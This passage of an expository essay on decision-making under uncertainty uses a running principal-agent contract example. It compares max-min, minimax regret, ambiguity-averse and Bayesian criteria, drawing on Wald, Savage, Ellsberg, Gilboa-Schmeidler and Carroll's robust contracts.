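Wald also proved that, under fairly general conditions, a minimax procedure is the best one for some prior. Here that prior puts all its weight on T2, so a max-min principal acts like a Bayesian who is certain that the agent has the shortcut. That is odd for a principal who says she has no idea which technology he has. Wald treated priors as a mathematical device. His complete class theorem says, roughly, that for any procedure there is a Bayesian one that does at least as well whatever the true distribution. For example, if T1, T2 and T3 are the only possible technologies,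 a share of 0.32 does better than 0.40 under all three, so no prior favors 0.40.

### Savage's ladder

Leonard Savage admired Wald's theory, which he reviewed in *The Theory of Statistical Decision* (1951), but objected that minimizing the largest negative payoff is too pessimistic and can make evidence worthless. *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972), a revised edition of his 1954 book, illustrates the objection with a ladder that may be defective. Using the ladder yields 1 if it is sound and −10 if it is defective. Replacing it costs 1 in either case.

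Suppose the owner can run a free test that is right 90% of the time. If he follows its result, his expected payoff is 0.8 when the ladder is sound and −1.9 when it is defective. Since −1.9 is worse than the −1 he gets by throwing the ladder away, under the max-min criterion he should throw it away whatever the test shows. A more accurate test would change this only if it never passed a defective ladder.

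The principal in the running example would treat tests the same way. Suppose a free test identifies the agent's technology 99% of the time, and otherwise indicates one of the other two at random. If she offers the best share for whichever technology the test indicates, her expected payoff rises from 68 to 83.9 in T1 and from 340 to 378.3 in T3. In T2 it falls from 68 to 67.7, so under the max-min criterion she should ignore the test and offer 0.32.

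Savage's remedy was to minimize the largest regret instead. Under this rule, the ladder's owner follows the test, because the largest regret from doing so is 0.9, compared with 2 from always throwing the ladder away. The principal also follows her test, which cuts her largest regret from 30 to 1.7. Savage thought Wald had half intended this rule, because in the problems Wald regarded as typical, the best option in every state has zero loss, so minimizing the largest regret is the same as minimizing the largest loss.

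Savage did not think regret was always a good guide either. He imagined an even-money bet, made in the early 1950s, that internal combustion engines in American cars would not be obsolete by 1970. Someone who refuses the bet regrets it if he would have won, and someone who takes it regrets it if he loses. The two regrets are equal, so under the rule he should decide by tossing a coin. Yet Savage expected his readers to see the bet as an excellent investment. Like max-min, the regret criterion leaves out everything a person knows about how likely the states are.

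He therefore defended the criterion only as a rule of thumb for cases where it keeps the largest regret small compared with the regrets that other serious options risk. In the running example, this favors 0.24, whose largest regret is 30, over 0.16, whose largest regret is 296. It gives much less reason to prefer 0.24 to 0.32, whose largest regret is 40. He also admitted that the rule is "flagrantly undemocratic" as a compromise for committees, because an opinion has the same influence however many members hold it. Members could also gain by misstating their opinions.

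In another example from his book, someone estimates a coin's chance of heads from 100,000 tosses. The minimax estimate improves on the ordinary one, the observed fraction of heads, by at most about 0.6% in expected squared error, and only if the true chance is within about 0.04 of one half. For any other true chance, the ordinary estimate is better, often by much more. The max-min share in the running example has a similar defect. Raising the share from 0.32 to 0.40 increases the guarantee over all technologies from 34 to 36, but lowers the principal's payoff by 8 in T1 and T2 and by 40 in T3.

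According to Giocoli, by 1961 Savage was calling the minimax theory of statistics "an acknowledged failure". His book had tried to justify existing statistical methods, including minimax rules, using subjective probability, but he came to think this could not be done. Economists instead took up the first half of the book, which contains his axioms for the Bayesian criterion.

Two of those axioms matter most here. The first is that a person can rank all the options independently of which ones are available. The second, the sure-thing principle, is that if two options have the same payoff in some event, the choice between them should not depend on what that payoff is. Together with some technical axioms, these imply that the person acts as if she had a prior and maximized expected utility. Max-min produces a fixed ranking but violates the sure-thing principle. Minimax regret does not produce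 a fixed ranking, because adding an option can reverse the order of two others.

### What each criterion gives up

In *Games Against Nature* (1951, published in 1954), Milnor compared the criteria against a list of conditions that each seem reasonable for someone who knows the payoffs but not how likely the states are. He showed that no criterion satisfies all of them. Leonid Hurwicz had characterized a rule of his own before Milnor's paper, using axioms he credited to Herman Chernoff, according to *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020).

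| Criterion | Condition it violates |
|---|---|
| Max-min | Adding the same amount to every payoff in one column does not change the ranking |
| Minimax regret | Adding a new contract does not change the ranking of the old ones |
| Equal probabilities | Listing a technology twice does not change the ranking |

To see why the first condition is attractive, suppose the principal holds an insurance policy that pays her 50 if the agent has the shortcut. The payment is the same whatever contract she offers, so it seems irrelevant to her choice. Yet it makes a max-min principal switch from 0.32 to 0.16. The policy raises all her payoffs in T2 by 50, so T2 is no longer the worst case, and the contracts 0.16, 0.24 and 0.32 now guarantee her 84, 76 and 68. The policy changes nothing for a principal who minimizes maximum regret, because her benchmark in T2 also rises by 50.

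A principal who gives each technology the same probability, as the mathematician Laplace recommended, can change her choice of contract just by describing the same possibilities in more detail. With T1, T2 and T3 on the list, a share of 0.24 has an average payoff of 164.7 and a share of 0.32 has 158.7, so she chooses 0.24. Suppose there are two ways of taking the shortcut, with the same output and cost, and she lists them as separate technologies. The averages become 133 and 136, so she switches to 0.32.

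A Bayesian with a considered prior would split the probability of T2 between the two versions and choose as before. But she violates another of Milnor's conditions, symmetry, which requires her to treat every technology alike. Symmetry and indifference to repeated columns together describe complete ignorance, since no technology counts as more likely than another and splitting one into identical versions doesn't affect the choice. Max-min and minimax regret satisfy both conditions, so Milnor's results support them for a principal who knows nothing about likelihoods, but not for one who thinks a breakthrough is improbable.

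Hurwicz's rule takes a weighted average of the best and worst payoffs in each row, where the weight on the best payoff expresses optimism. In the running example it selects 0.32 if that weight is less than 3/7, and 0.24 otherwise. It satisfies symmetry and is unaffected by repeated columns, but it violates the same condition that max-min violates. It can also rank a mixture of two equally good options below both.

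Writers who accept Milnor's framework disagree about which condition to drop. TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010) treats the condition that minimax regret violates as particularly important, so it favors assigning equal probabilities to the states. Anunrojwong, Balseiro and Besbes (2024), in *The Best of Many Robustness Criteria in Decision Making*, look instead for a decision that does fairly well under all three of max-min, minimax regret and the competitive ratio.

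One study considers a seller who knows only the mean and the upper limit of buyers' values. A pricing rule designed for any one of the criteria can fall to 68% or less of the best possible performance on another, but some rule always achieves at least 92% on all three. By the same measure, a share of 0.32 in the running example scores 100% on the guarantee and the competitive ratio and 75% on regret (30/40). A share of 0.24 scores 56% on the guarantee. This is a practical argument for 0.32 if all three criteria deserve equal weight.

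### Ellsberg's urn

Daniel Ellsberg attacked the sure-thing principle in 1961 with the example of an urn holding 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. A winning bet pays 100. When people choose between a bet on red and a bet on black, they often choose red. When they choose between a bet on "red or yellow" and a bet on "black or yellow", many choose "black or yellow".

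| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow | Lowest expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 100 | 0 | 0 | 33.3 |
| Black | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Red or yellow | 100 | 0 | 100 | 33.3 |
| Black or yellow | 0 | 100 | 100 | 66.7 |

No single prior fits both choices, because preferring red to black means thinking red more likely, while preferring "black or yellow" to "red or yellow" means thinking black more likely. The choices also violate the sure-thing principle, because the two pairs of bets differ only in what they pay when the ball is yellow, and within each pair both bets pay the same in that case.

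One explanation for these choices is that the bettor compares each bet's lowest expected payoff over all the possible mixtures of black and yellow, shown in the last column. The preferred bet has the higher figure in both pairs. Wald's rule applied to the three colors would not explain the choices, because each bet can lose and so has a worst payoff of zero. The explanation depends on the bettor knowing that exactly a third of the balls are red, so that she is cautious only about the mixture of black and yellow.

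### A theorem about sets of priors

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler made this idea precise in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (1989). In their framework, an option gives a lottery with known odds in each state of the world. They assume that a person's preferences satisfy the following axioms:

- *Ordering*: she can compare any two options, and her preferences are transitive.
- *Continuity*: very small changes in an option do not turn a strict preference around.
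- *Monotonicity*: if one option is at least as good as another in every state, she likes it at least as much.
- *Nondegeneracy*: she is not indifferent between all options.
- *Certainty independence*: if she prefers $f$ to $g$, she also prefers a mixture of $f$ with a sure payoff to the same mixture of $g$ with that payoff.
- *Uncertainty aversion*: if she is indifferent between $f$ and $g$, she likes a mixture of the two at least as much as either.

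They prove that these axioms hold exactly when she ranks options by

$$V(f) = \min_{p \in C} E_p[u(f)]$$

for some utility function $u$ and some set $C$ of priors. The set is closed and convex, and her preferences determine it uniquely.

The first four axioms are also part of the usual Bayesian theory, which requires independence for mixtures with any option. Gilboa and Schmeidler require it only for mixtures with sure payoffs, because an uncertain option can act as a hedge. In Ellsberg's urn, a bet on black and a bet on yellow each have a lowest expected payoff of zero. Tossing a fair coin to choose between them gives a one-in-three chance of winning whatever the urn contains. Someone who dislikes not knowing the odds can reasonably prefer the coin toss to either bet, as uncertainty aversion allows. Mixing in a sure payoff provides no hedge, so it shouldn't change how she ranks two options.

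In the proof, the first four axioms let the person assign each option a sure utility that she considers equally good. Certainty independence implies that if all the utilities in an option rise by the same amount, its value rises by that amount, and that if they all double, its value doubles. Uncertainty aversion implies that the value of an average of options is at least the average of their values, so the value function is concave. A concave function is the lower envelope of the planes that touch it from above. Given the other properties, each plane is an expected utility under some prior, so the value function is a minimum of expected utilities over priors. If she were always indifferent to mixing, one plane would be enough and she would be a Bayesian with a single prior.

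### How large is the set?

This theorem, which economists often cite in support of worst-case contracts, shows only that there is some set of priors. The set may contain a single prior, or a few that are close together. Minimizing over every technology corresponds to the largest set, which includes, for each possible technology, a prior that assigns it probability one. The theorem gives no reason to choose the largest set. Milnor's symmetry condition would help to justify that choice, but only if the principal has no idea which technologies are more likely.

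Between the extremes, the principal might use a prior $p$ but suspect that it is wrong. One way to express this is to give the prior a weight of $1-\varepsilon$ and the worst technology for each contract a weight of $\varepsilon$:

$$(1-\varepsilon)\sum_A p(A)\,V(\alpha, A) + \varepsilon \min_A V(\alpha, A).$$

One criterion puts weight $1-\varepsilon$ on the expected payoff under a prior $p$ and weight $\varepsilon$ on the worst-case payoff. This equals the minimum expected payoff over all priors that mix $p$ with any other prior in these proportions, so it satisfies Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms. It is the Bayesian criterion at $\varepsilon = 0$ and max-min at $\varepsilon = 1$.

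The next table uses the prior (0.85, 0.14, 0.01) and takes the worst of T1, T2 and T3.

| Weight on the worst technology | Share 0.16 | Share 0.24 | Share 0.32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **78.1** | 73.7 | 70.7 |
| 0.1 | **74.5** | 70.1 | 70.4 |
| 0.2 | **70.9** | 66.6 | 70.2 |
| 0.3 | 67.3 | 63.0 | **69.9** |
| 1 | 42 | 38 | **68** |

The shares 0.16 and 0.32 tie when $78.12 - 36.12\varepsilon = 70.72 - 2.72\varepsilon$, at $\varepsilon \approx 0.22$. A principal who puts less weight than this on the worst technology chooses the Bayesian share, 0.16, even though she is averse to ambiguity and satisfies every axiom. With the prior (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), she switches from a share of 0.24 to 0.32 at $\varepsilon \approx 0.18$.

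If the principal keeps the first prior but lets the worst case range over every technology that contains the known action, the share she offers rises with the weight she puts on the worst case. She offers 0.16 up to a weight of about 0.15, 0.24 up to about 0.26, and 0.32 up to about 0.65. The share then rises gradually and reaches the max-min level of 0.40 only when the weight is 1, which means she disregards her prior completely. A principal who gives her prior any weight should therefore offer less than 0.40.

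She has no obvious way to choose $\varepsilon$. Setting the weight at 0.25 rather than 0.20 is as hard to justify as giving a breakthrough a 2.5% chance rather than a 1% chance. But the calculation shows how much she must distrust her prior before it stops determining the contract.

### Regret with a set of priors

*Regret Aversion and Opportunity Dependence* (Hayashi, 2008) gives axioms for a person who anticipates regret but also has views about likelihood. In one special case, minimax regret with a set of priors, she minimizes the largest expected regret over the set. Savage's rule is the version in which the set contains every prior.

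Stoye compares several models of minimax regret. They all restore full independence, provided the person mixes everything on the menu with the same option. They drop the condition that adding an option never affects the choice among the others, and instead let a new option affect that choice only if it would be strictly the best one in some state. A contract that never raises the principal's benchmark therefore can't affect her choice among the others. So both max-min and minimax regret depart from the Bayesian axioms in a limited way, the first by weakening independence and the second by letting the choice between options depend on what else is on the menu.

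The size of the set matters even more for regret. Under the prior (0.85, 0.14, 0.01), the expected regrets of 0.16, 0.24 and 0.32 are 6.6, 11.0 and 14.0, while their largest regrets are 296, 30 and 40. If the principal again puts a weight of $1-\varepsilon$ on her prior and $\varepsilon$ on the worst case for each share, she switches from 0.16 to 0.24 when

$$11.0(1-\varepsilon) + 30\varepsilon < 6.6(1-\varepsilon) + 296\varepsilon,$$

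which happens at $\varepsilon \approx 0.016$. So a doubt of less than 2% is enough to change the contract of a principal who fears regret, compared with 22% for one who fears low payoffs. The breakthrough is the reason, because missing it costs so much.

### Smoother forms of caution

The minimum over a set depends on only one prior for each contract and ignores the rest. Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji proposed an alternative in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity* (2005). In their model, the principal gives each technology a probability, but applies a concave function $\phi$ to her expected payoff under that technology before averaging:

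$$\sum_A p(A)\,\phi\big(V(\alpha, A)\big).$$

The probabilities represent the principal's beliefs, and the curvature of $\phi$ represents how much she dislikes being unsure. In Gilboa and Schmeidler's model, by contrast, a large set of priors may reflect either ignorance or a dislike of ignorance. If $\phi$ is linear, the principal is a Bayesian. As $\phi$ becomes more curved, her choice approaches max-min over the technologies with positive probability.

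With $\phi(x) = -e^{-\gamma x}$ and the prior (0.85, 0.14, 0.01), the principal offers 0.16 until $\gamma$ reaches about 0.06, then switches to 0.32. At that $\gamma$, she values an even chance of two technologies that give her 42 and 84 at about 52, compared with the average of 63. She therefore departs from the Bayesian contract only if she is quite averse to ambiguity.

Simone Cerreia-Vioglio, Lars Peter Hansen, Fabio Maccheroni and Massimo Marinacci start from a different worry in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (2025). Their decision maker has a set $Q$ of models that she takes seriously, but suspects that none of them is exactly right. She therefore also considers other distributions, with a penalty that grows with their distance from the nearest model. One version of the criterion ranks contracts by

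$$\min_p \left\{ \sum_A p(A)\,V(\alpha, A) + \lambda \min_{q \in Q} R(p \,\|\, q) \right\},$$

where $R(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_A p(A)\ln[p(A)/q(A)]$ is the relative entropy of $p$ with respect to $q$. A small $\lambda$ means that she fears large errors. As $\lambda$ grows, she trusts the models more, and the rule approaches max-min over $Q$ alone.

If $Q$ contains only the prior above, this criterion ranks contracts exactly as the smooth model does with $\gamma = 1/\lambda$, so the principal switches to a share of 0.32 when $\lambda$ falls to about 17. At that $\lambda$, the distribution the principal is guarding against with a share of 0.16, which is the one that minimizes the formula, raises the probability of T2 from 14% to about 66%.

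However, relative entropy is infinite for any distribution that gives weight to a technology outside every model. A principal whose models contain only T1, T2 and T3 therefore gets no protection against a slightly more productive shortcut. The approach protects her only against wrong probabilities for technologies she has thought of. To guard against actions she has left out, she needs either another measure of distance or Carroll's much larger set of technologies.

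Carroll mentions an earlier rule of this type, by Hansen and Thomas Sargent, which allows worse performance in environments farther from the principal's main model. Jianjun Miao and Alejandro Rivera used it to study long-term financial contracts. Such rules avoid a sharp boundary between technologies that count fully and those that do not count at all.

### The Bayesian critique

Savage's account is still the mainstream view of rational choice in economics, as *Leonard Savage, the Ellsberg paradox and the debate on subjective probabilities* observes. In *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature: A Critical Assessment* (2009), Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein defend it against the newer models. They argue that the choices people make in Ellsberg's urn experiments may be a mistake, and that theorists should not build a model of rationality around them. In ordinary life, someone who offers a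 bet often knows more than the person who takes it, so suspicion is a sensible habit. People may carry this habit into the experiments, where nobody is trying to exploit them.

Their other objection concerns choices made over time. Suppose the bettor in Ellsberg's example has bet on "black or yellow" and then learns that the ball is not yellow. She may now keep black or switch to red. If she updates each of her priors by Bayes' rule, the probability of red lies between 1/3 and 1, and the probability of black between 0 and 2/3. Red has the higher minimum, so she switches. But keeping her bet if the ball is yellow and switching to red otherwise amounts to betting on "red or yellow", whose lowest expected payoff was 33.3, compared with 66.7 for her original bet. If she foresees this, she may pay to avoid free information.

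Economists call this dynamic inconsistency. It can't happen to a Bayesian who updates by Bayes' rule, because learning that the ball isn't yellow never changes how she ranks black against red.

Marciano Siniscalchi's *Two out of Three Ain't Bad* (2009), one of several replies to the critique, argues that refusing free information can be rational. Information still has value for a person who is averse to ambiguity, but so does commitment, and she may turn down the information to keep herself from abandoning a good plan. This argument is easy to accept for a principal who can sign a binding contract before she learns anything, but less so for one who must keep making new contracts.

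Gilboa, Andrew Postlewaite and Schmeidler reply in *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?* (2009) that rationality requires a person to be able to justify her beliefs, as well as to be consistent. If she has no information, any particular prior is arbitrary, and they think it more rational to admit that she has no prior than to invent one. They add that Savage's axioms are less compelling when a theorist has constructed the states of the world, as is surely the case with a list of all the technologies an agent might have.

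Carroll answers the objection that nobody really maximizes a worst case by saying that hardly anybody has a complete prior and maximizes expected utility either. He sees both as simplified models of something in between. Even Savage admitted to "an aura of vagueness" about many of his probability judgments, and thought that it could sometimes justify a minimax choice. These replies show that a principal may reasonably decline to adopt a single prior, but not that she should allow every possible prior. Most of them are also consistent with using a small set of priors.

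### Updating a set of priors

The size of the set of priors also determines whether the principal can learn. Suppose she updates every prior in the largest set after the 99% accurate test. One of these priors is certain of T2, and no result that could occur in T2 will change it. The same is true of the priors that are certain of T1 or T3, so after the test she is as ignorant as before, which is another form of the problem in Savage's ladder.

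A smaller set of priors works better. Suppose the principal gives a weight of 0.78 to the prior (0.85, 0.14, 0.01) and allows the remaining 0.22 to be distributed in any way. Before the test, the highest probability of T2 in her set is about 33%. If the test points to T1, that maximum falls to about 0.25%, and she confidently offers 0.16.

A principal who uses the largest set can learn only from evidence that rules technologies out. Seeing an agent take an action does this, because it rules out every technology without that action. Chang Liu's *Robust Contracts with Exploration* studies a principal who hires two agents in turn. She learns the output distribution and cost of the action the first agent chose before she offers the second a contract. Liu concedes that observing the cost is a strong assumption.

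Liu avoids dynamic inconsistency by specifying which technologies the principal considers possible after each observation. She works backward, finding the best guarantee for the second period first and including it in her calculation for the first. This follows a construction by Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider (2003), who identified special sets of priors under which a max-min decision maker never wants to abandon her plan. But the principal still has to decide how the two agents' technologies are related, and Liu considers three possibilities:

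- *Independent technology*: the second agent may have any technology that contains the known actions, so the first agent's choice reveals nothing about it.
- *Advancing technology*: the second agent has every action that the first one had, and perhaps others.
- *Constant technology*: the two agents have exactly the same actions. The principal can then also rule out any action that the first agent would have preferred to the one he took.

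Suppose the principal in the running example offers the first agent a share of 0.40. The next table applies Liu's formulas to three actions he might choose. Each entry shows the principal's guarantee from the second agent, followed by the share that secures it.

| First agent's action | Independent | Advancing | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output 100, cost 16 (the known action) | 36 (0.40) | 36 (0.40) | 60 (0.40) |
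| Output 64, cost 0 | 36 (0.40) | 64 (0) | 64 (0) |
| Output 70, cost 3 | 36 (0.40) | 44.0 (0.21) | 45.5 (0.48) |

If the first agent takes the known action, a principal who assumes constant technology learns that neither agent has anything he likes better at a share of 0.40. She can repeat the contract and count on 60. If she instead assumes advancing technology, her guarantee stays at 36 because the second agent might have a new shortcut. If the first agent produces 64 at no cost to himself, she can pay the second agent nothing and still count on 64 under either assumption.

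In the last row, the same observation leads the principal to raise the agent's share if technology is constant and to cut it if technology is advancing. At a share of 0.40, the first agent gets 70 × 0.40 − 3 = 25 from the action he chose, only 1 more than he would have got from the known action. With constant technology, the principal can bring the second agent back toward the known action by giving him a further 13% of what she would have kept under the old contract. This raises his share to 0.48 and guarantees her $(\sqrt{60} - \sqrt{1})^2 \approx 45.5$. With advancing technology, the second agent might still prefer a new action, so she does better to treat the observed action as the known one and cut the share to $\sqrt{3/70} \approx 0.21$.

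Liu proves that the principal can achieve her best overall guarantee with linear contracts in both periods under all three assumptions. When the technology is constant, the best second contract after a nonlinear first contract might also be nonlinear, because the first agent's choice has ruled out some of the actions that make complicated contracts risky. A linear first contract is still optimal, and the best second contract after it is linear too.

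The max-min criterion does not determine which of the three assumptions the principal should make. Liu gives the example of someone who hires gig workers through an online platform and expects them to have had similar training. Whether the next worker can do exactly what the last one could, or perhaps more, depends on the workers. She can't settle this by being cautious, because the assumption that gives the lowest guarantee also prevents her from learning anything.

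## Testing whether a worst-case contract is too pessimistic

Economists who use the max-min criterion still take seriously Savage's complaint that it is too pessimistic. Brooks (2026), in *Informational Robustness in Mechanism Design*, puts "Overly pessimistic" first in a list of its drawbacks and thinks the profession is still struggling to justify the criterion. But the complaint is too vague to settle whether the principal should give up a contract that guarantees her 36. She can make it more precise by calculating what the guarantee costs, asking whether the agent could have the technology it protects her from, comparing the contract with others that guarantee as much, and checking what happens if her assumptions are slightly wrong.

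### What the guarantee costs

If the agent has only the known actions, a share of 0.40 earns the principal 24 less than a share of 0.16 would. More generally, if the known action has mean output $E$ and cost $c$, she could earn $E - c$, but with the max-min share $\alpha^* = \sqrt{c/E}$ she earns $E - \sqrt{cE}$. As a fraction of what she could have earned, her loss is

$$\frac{\sqrt{cE} - c}{E - c} = \frac{\alpha^*}{1+\alpha^*}.$$

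This is 29% in the example. It is small when the work is cheap relative to its output, and it never reaches one half.

The next table shows what she gets for the money as she raises the share in steps. Each step costs her 4 in T1.

| Agent's share | Payoff in T1 | Guarantee, all technologies | Guarantee gained per unit given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 84 | 0 | – |
| 0.20 | 80 | 16 | 4.0 |
| 0.24 | 76 | 25.3 | 2.3 |
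| 0.28 | 72 | 30.9 | 1.4 |
| 0.32 | 68 | 34 | 0.8 |
| 0.36 | 64 | 35.6 | 0.4 |
| 0.40 | 60 | 36 | 0.1 |

The first 4 units the principal gives up provide a guarantee of 16, and the last 4 add less than 0.5. Above a share of $\alpha^*/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.28, each further unit she gives up adds less than one unit to the guarantee. At a share of 0.28, she gets 86% of the best guarantee while giving up about half as much as at 0.40. So she can take unknown actions seriously and still think that a share of 0.40 is too high.

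### Whether the worst technology is plausible

Giving up payoff to guard against a worst case makes sense only if that case could happen. In *Informational Robustness in Mechanism Design*, Brooks and Du (2025) compare a mechanism that earns the designer 1 in every case with another that earns 2 in every case but one, where it earns nothing. The max-min criterion selects the first, although a Bayesian would prefer the second unless she gave the bad case a probability above one half. Brooks and Du accept this as an objection to their own approach and advise designers to look at the worst case and judge whether it could happen. They study auctions and trade, where the designer doesn't know what the participants know, but the advice applies equally well to hidden action.

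For a share of 0.40, the worst case is an agent who can produce slightly more than 60 without effort. A salesperson with a popular product might be in this position, since many customers would buy anyway, but a bricklayer is less likely to be.

Brooks and Du also argue for studying worst cases, starting with an example from the economist Roger Myerson. In the late 1970s, Myerson used a computer to calculate revenue-maximizing auctions. In his first two examples, the bidders' values were correlated, and the seller earned as much as if she had known them. In the third, the values were independent, and the seller earned less because she didn't know them. Myerson built his theory on the third example, and it became the standard model of auctions. Brooks and Du think this was no coincidence, because the environments that are hardest for the designer tend to be simple, and mechanisms designed for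 them tend to work elsewhere too.

An environment's potential, the most that the designer could earn in it with any mechanism, measures how hard the environment is. In several auction and trading problems, the lowest potential of any environment equals the highest payoff that a mechanism can guarantee. The designer can then point to an environment in which no mechanism could have earned her more than her guarantee, and others can judge whether that environment is realistic.

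The principal in Carroll's model has no such defense if she offers a single contract. If she had known she faced the worst technology for a share of 0.40, she could have earned more than her guarantee by offering a different contract.

Some worst cases are so severe that every mechanism does equally badly. Brooks and Du consider a seller who values an item at either 0 or $h$, with equal probability, and a buyer who always values it at $g$ more than the seller does. Both know that trade would create a gain of $g$. Yet if $h$ is more than twice $g$, the buyer and seller can have information about the item's value that prevents almost all trade under any mechanism that balances its budget. The best guarantee is then zero, and every mechanism achieves it. Under the more familiar assumption that the seller knows the value and the buyer knows nothing, trade would still occur half the time. A designer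 who finds that all her options tie at zero should probably reconsider which cases to allow for.

She also can't justify those cases by arguing that they lead to a sensible contract. Ball and Kattwinkel (2024), in *Robust Robustness*, show that essentially any Bayesian choice is also a max-min choice for some set of priors. Suppose the principal likes the share of 0.24, which has an expected payoff of 129.2 under the prior (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). She can take the set of all priors on T1, T2 and T3 under which 0.24 earns at least 129.2. Over this set, 0.24 guarantees 129.2. Every other share has a lower guarantee, because the set includes the original prior, under which they all earn less. Ball and Kattwinkel conclude that the reason for choosing a set of priors has to come from outside the model.

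This makes one of Carroll's recommendations look risky. He advises theorists to start with a mechanism that seems reasonable, write down why it should perform well in many environments, and then look for a worst-case problem that it might solve. If the mechanism solves the problem, that is weaker evidence for it than it seems, because the theorist chose the problem to fit the mechanism.

Carroll defends worst-case models by arguing that they need not describe anyone's actual decision. He also points out that complete priors are rare, and he treats the max-min criterion as a precise way of stating that linear contracts work with very little information. That may help explain why such contracts are common, even if nobody who writes them is maximizing a guarantee. This defends the theorem well, but it is less useful to a principal who does maximize a guarantee, because she needs a set of technologies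 that she believes in.

### Contracts with the same guarantee

The max-min criterion compares contracts only by their worst case, so it can't rank contracts with equal guarantees. In the running example, any contract that pays 40 for an output of 100 and never pays more than 40% of output guarantees the principal 36, by the same argument as for the 0.40 share.

One such contract pays a bonus of 40 for any output of at least 100. The next table compares it with the 0.40 share and adds two technologies, each with the known actions and one costless action.

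| Technology | Bonus of 40 | Share of 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | 60 | 60 |
| T2 | 60 | 60 |
| T3 | 60 | 300 |
| Costless output of 70 | 60 | 42 |
| Costless output of 500 | 460 | 300 |

In T3, using the breakthrough would cost the agent 112 and earn him only the same 40, so he doesn't use it. Over the original three technologies, the share is never worse for the principal than the bonus and is better by 240 in T3, so the principal has no reason to offer the bonus.

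In 2017, Tilman Börgers made a related criticism of worst-case arguments for simple auctions. As Carroll summarizes it, some mechanisms with the best guarantee are weakly dominated, because the designer could add features that sometimes raise her payoff and never lower it. Carroll agrees that in such cases the worst-case criterion doesn't really single out the simple mechanism, but he thinks economists can still learn from studying it.

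Brooks and Du have a more practical answer. In an auction, the extra features would give bidders further choices, which could reveal what they know. Covering every possibility would require a bidding language as complicated as all the possibilities together. Brooks and Du doubt that real people would use such a mechanism as the designer intended, so its theoretical advantage might never appear in practice.

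*Screening for Choice Sets* (2026) uses a definition of dominance from Börgers, Li and Wang (2025). One mechanism dominates another if it gives the principal at least as high an expected payoff under every distribution and a higher one under at least one. The paper also uses the fact that a mechanism can't be dominated if it is the only best choice under some distribution, because every other mechanism does worse under that distribution.

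The max-min share can pass or fail this test, depending on which technologies the principal considers possible. If they are only T1, T2 and T3, a share of 0.32 dominates 0.40. If she considers every technology possible, no share dominates 0.40. To see why, suppose she assigns a probability of 80% to a costless action with an output of 60 and 20% to T1. A share of 0.40 then earns her 60 for certain, while every other share has an expected payoff below 60. For example, a share of 0.16 has an expected payoff of 57.1, and a share of zero has 48.

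Neither the bonus nor the share dominates the other over all technologies. If the agent can produce 500 for free, the bonus is better, because the principal pays only 40 for what he would have done anyway. Dominance therefore rules out few contracts when the set of technologies is very large. The principal must decide whether she cares more about costly breakthroughs or free ones, which is a judgment about likelihood that the max-min criterion was supposed to make unnecessary.

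### Errors just outside the assumptions

A guarantee covers only the cases the designer has allowed for. Ball and Kattwinkel ask how far her payoff can fall if the true case lies just outside them. In their example, a seller knows only the median of what a buyer might pay. If the median is 100, a price of 100 sells at least half the time, so it guarantees her an expected revenue of 50, and no other way of selling guarantees more. But if the median is really 99.9, the buyer might never be willing to pay 100, and she might earn nothing.

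Their example from Guo and Shmaya's work on project choice is closer to the principal's problem, although the agent's choice there is visible. An agent proposes a project, and the principal doesn't know what other projects he could have proposed. Suppose payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and every project is worth at least 0.5 to the agent. The rule with the smallest maximum regret approves any project worth at least 2/3 to the principal. If a project is worth less than that to her, she approves it with probability 0.5 divided by its value to the agent. Her regret is then at most 1/3.

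Suppose the agent has one project worth 0.5 to him and 1 to the principal, and another worth 1 to him and nothing to her. If he proposes the second, he has an even chance of getting 1, so he is indifferent between the two and proposes the first. If the first project is worth 0.49 to him instead, he proposes the second, and her regret jumps from 0 to 1, three times the supposed maximum.

The 0.32 share had a similar weakness when the principal considered only T1, T2 and T3, since a shortcut with an output of 51 instead of 50 cut her payoff to about half the guarantee. The 0.40 share's guarantee over all technologies is much safer, falling only from 36 to 34.5 if the known action costs 17 instead of 16. Ball and Kattwinkel report that in Carroll's model the guarantee of any single contract survives small errors, but the guarantee of a menu may not, because a small change in what the agent can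 do may lead him to pick a different contract from the menu.

Antić (2021) points out in *Contracting with Unknown Technologies* that Carroll's model assumes continuous contracts, and the bonus isn't continuous. Suppose the known action really produces 99.9 instead of 100. The agent then never earns the bonus, so he has no reason to work, and the guarantee drops from 36 to zero. The principal could make the contract continuous by letting pay rise steadily from 0 to 40 as output goes from 99 to 100, but the same error of 0.1 would still lower the guarantee to 30, which is a large drop. With the 0.40 share, the guarantee falls only to 35.9. The share's lower sensitivity to such errors is a better reason to prefer it to the bonus than the guarantees themselves.

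The kind of information the designer relies on matters more than allowing for a few extra cases, because there will usually be others just outside the new boundary. Suppose a seller assumes that the buyer's average value is 50, and the truth is an even chance of 0 or 99.9. The true average is 49.95, so shifting a tiny probability to a higher value would bring it to 50. That can't change expected revenue by much, so any guarantee that holds for an average of exactly 50 nearly holds here too. If she had instead assumed a median of 100, half the probability would have to shift to match it. Ball and Kattwinkel therefore recommend guarantees based on estimated averages over those based on medians or on limits to what is possible.

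### Ruling out some technologies

If the worst-case technology is implausible, the principal can exclude it. Brooks and Du suggest the same remedy for auctions in which bidders in the worst case have more information than is plausible. In the contract problem, the principal can assume a lower bound on the agent's costs, and Carroll proved that some linear contract still has the best guarantee under that assumption.

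Suppose she knows that each unit of expected output costs the agent at least $b$. This excludes free shortcuts. To tempt him away from the known action, an action with mean output $m$ must satisfy $\alpha m - bm \ge \alpha E - c$, so for shares above $b$ her guarantee becomes

$$(1-\alpha)\,\frac{\alpha E - c}{\alpha - b}, \qquad \text{which is highest at} \qquad \alpha = b + \sqrt{\frac{(1-b)(c - bE)}{E}}.$$

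| Lowest cost per unit of output | Best share | Guarantee | Payoff in T1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 36 | 60 |
| 0.05 | 0.37 | 41.3 | 62.7 |
| 0.10 | 0.33 | 49.5 | 66.8 |
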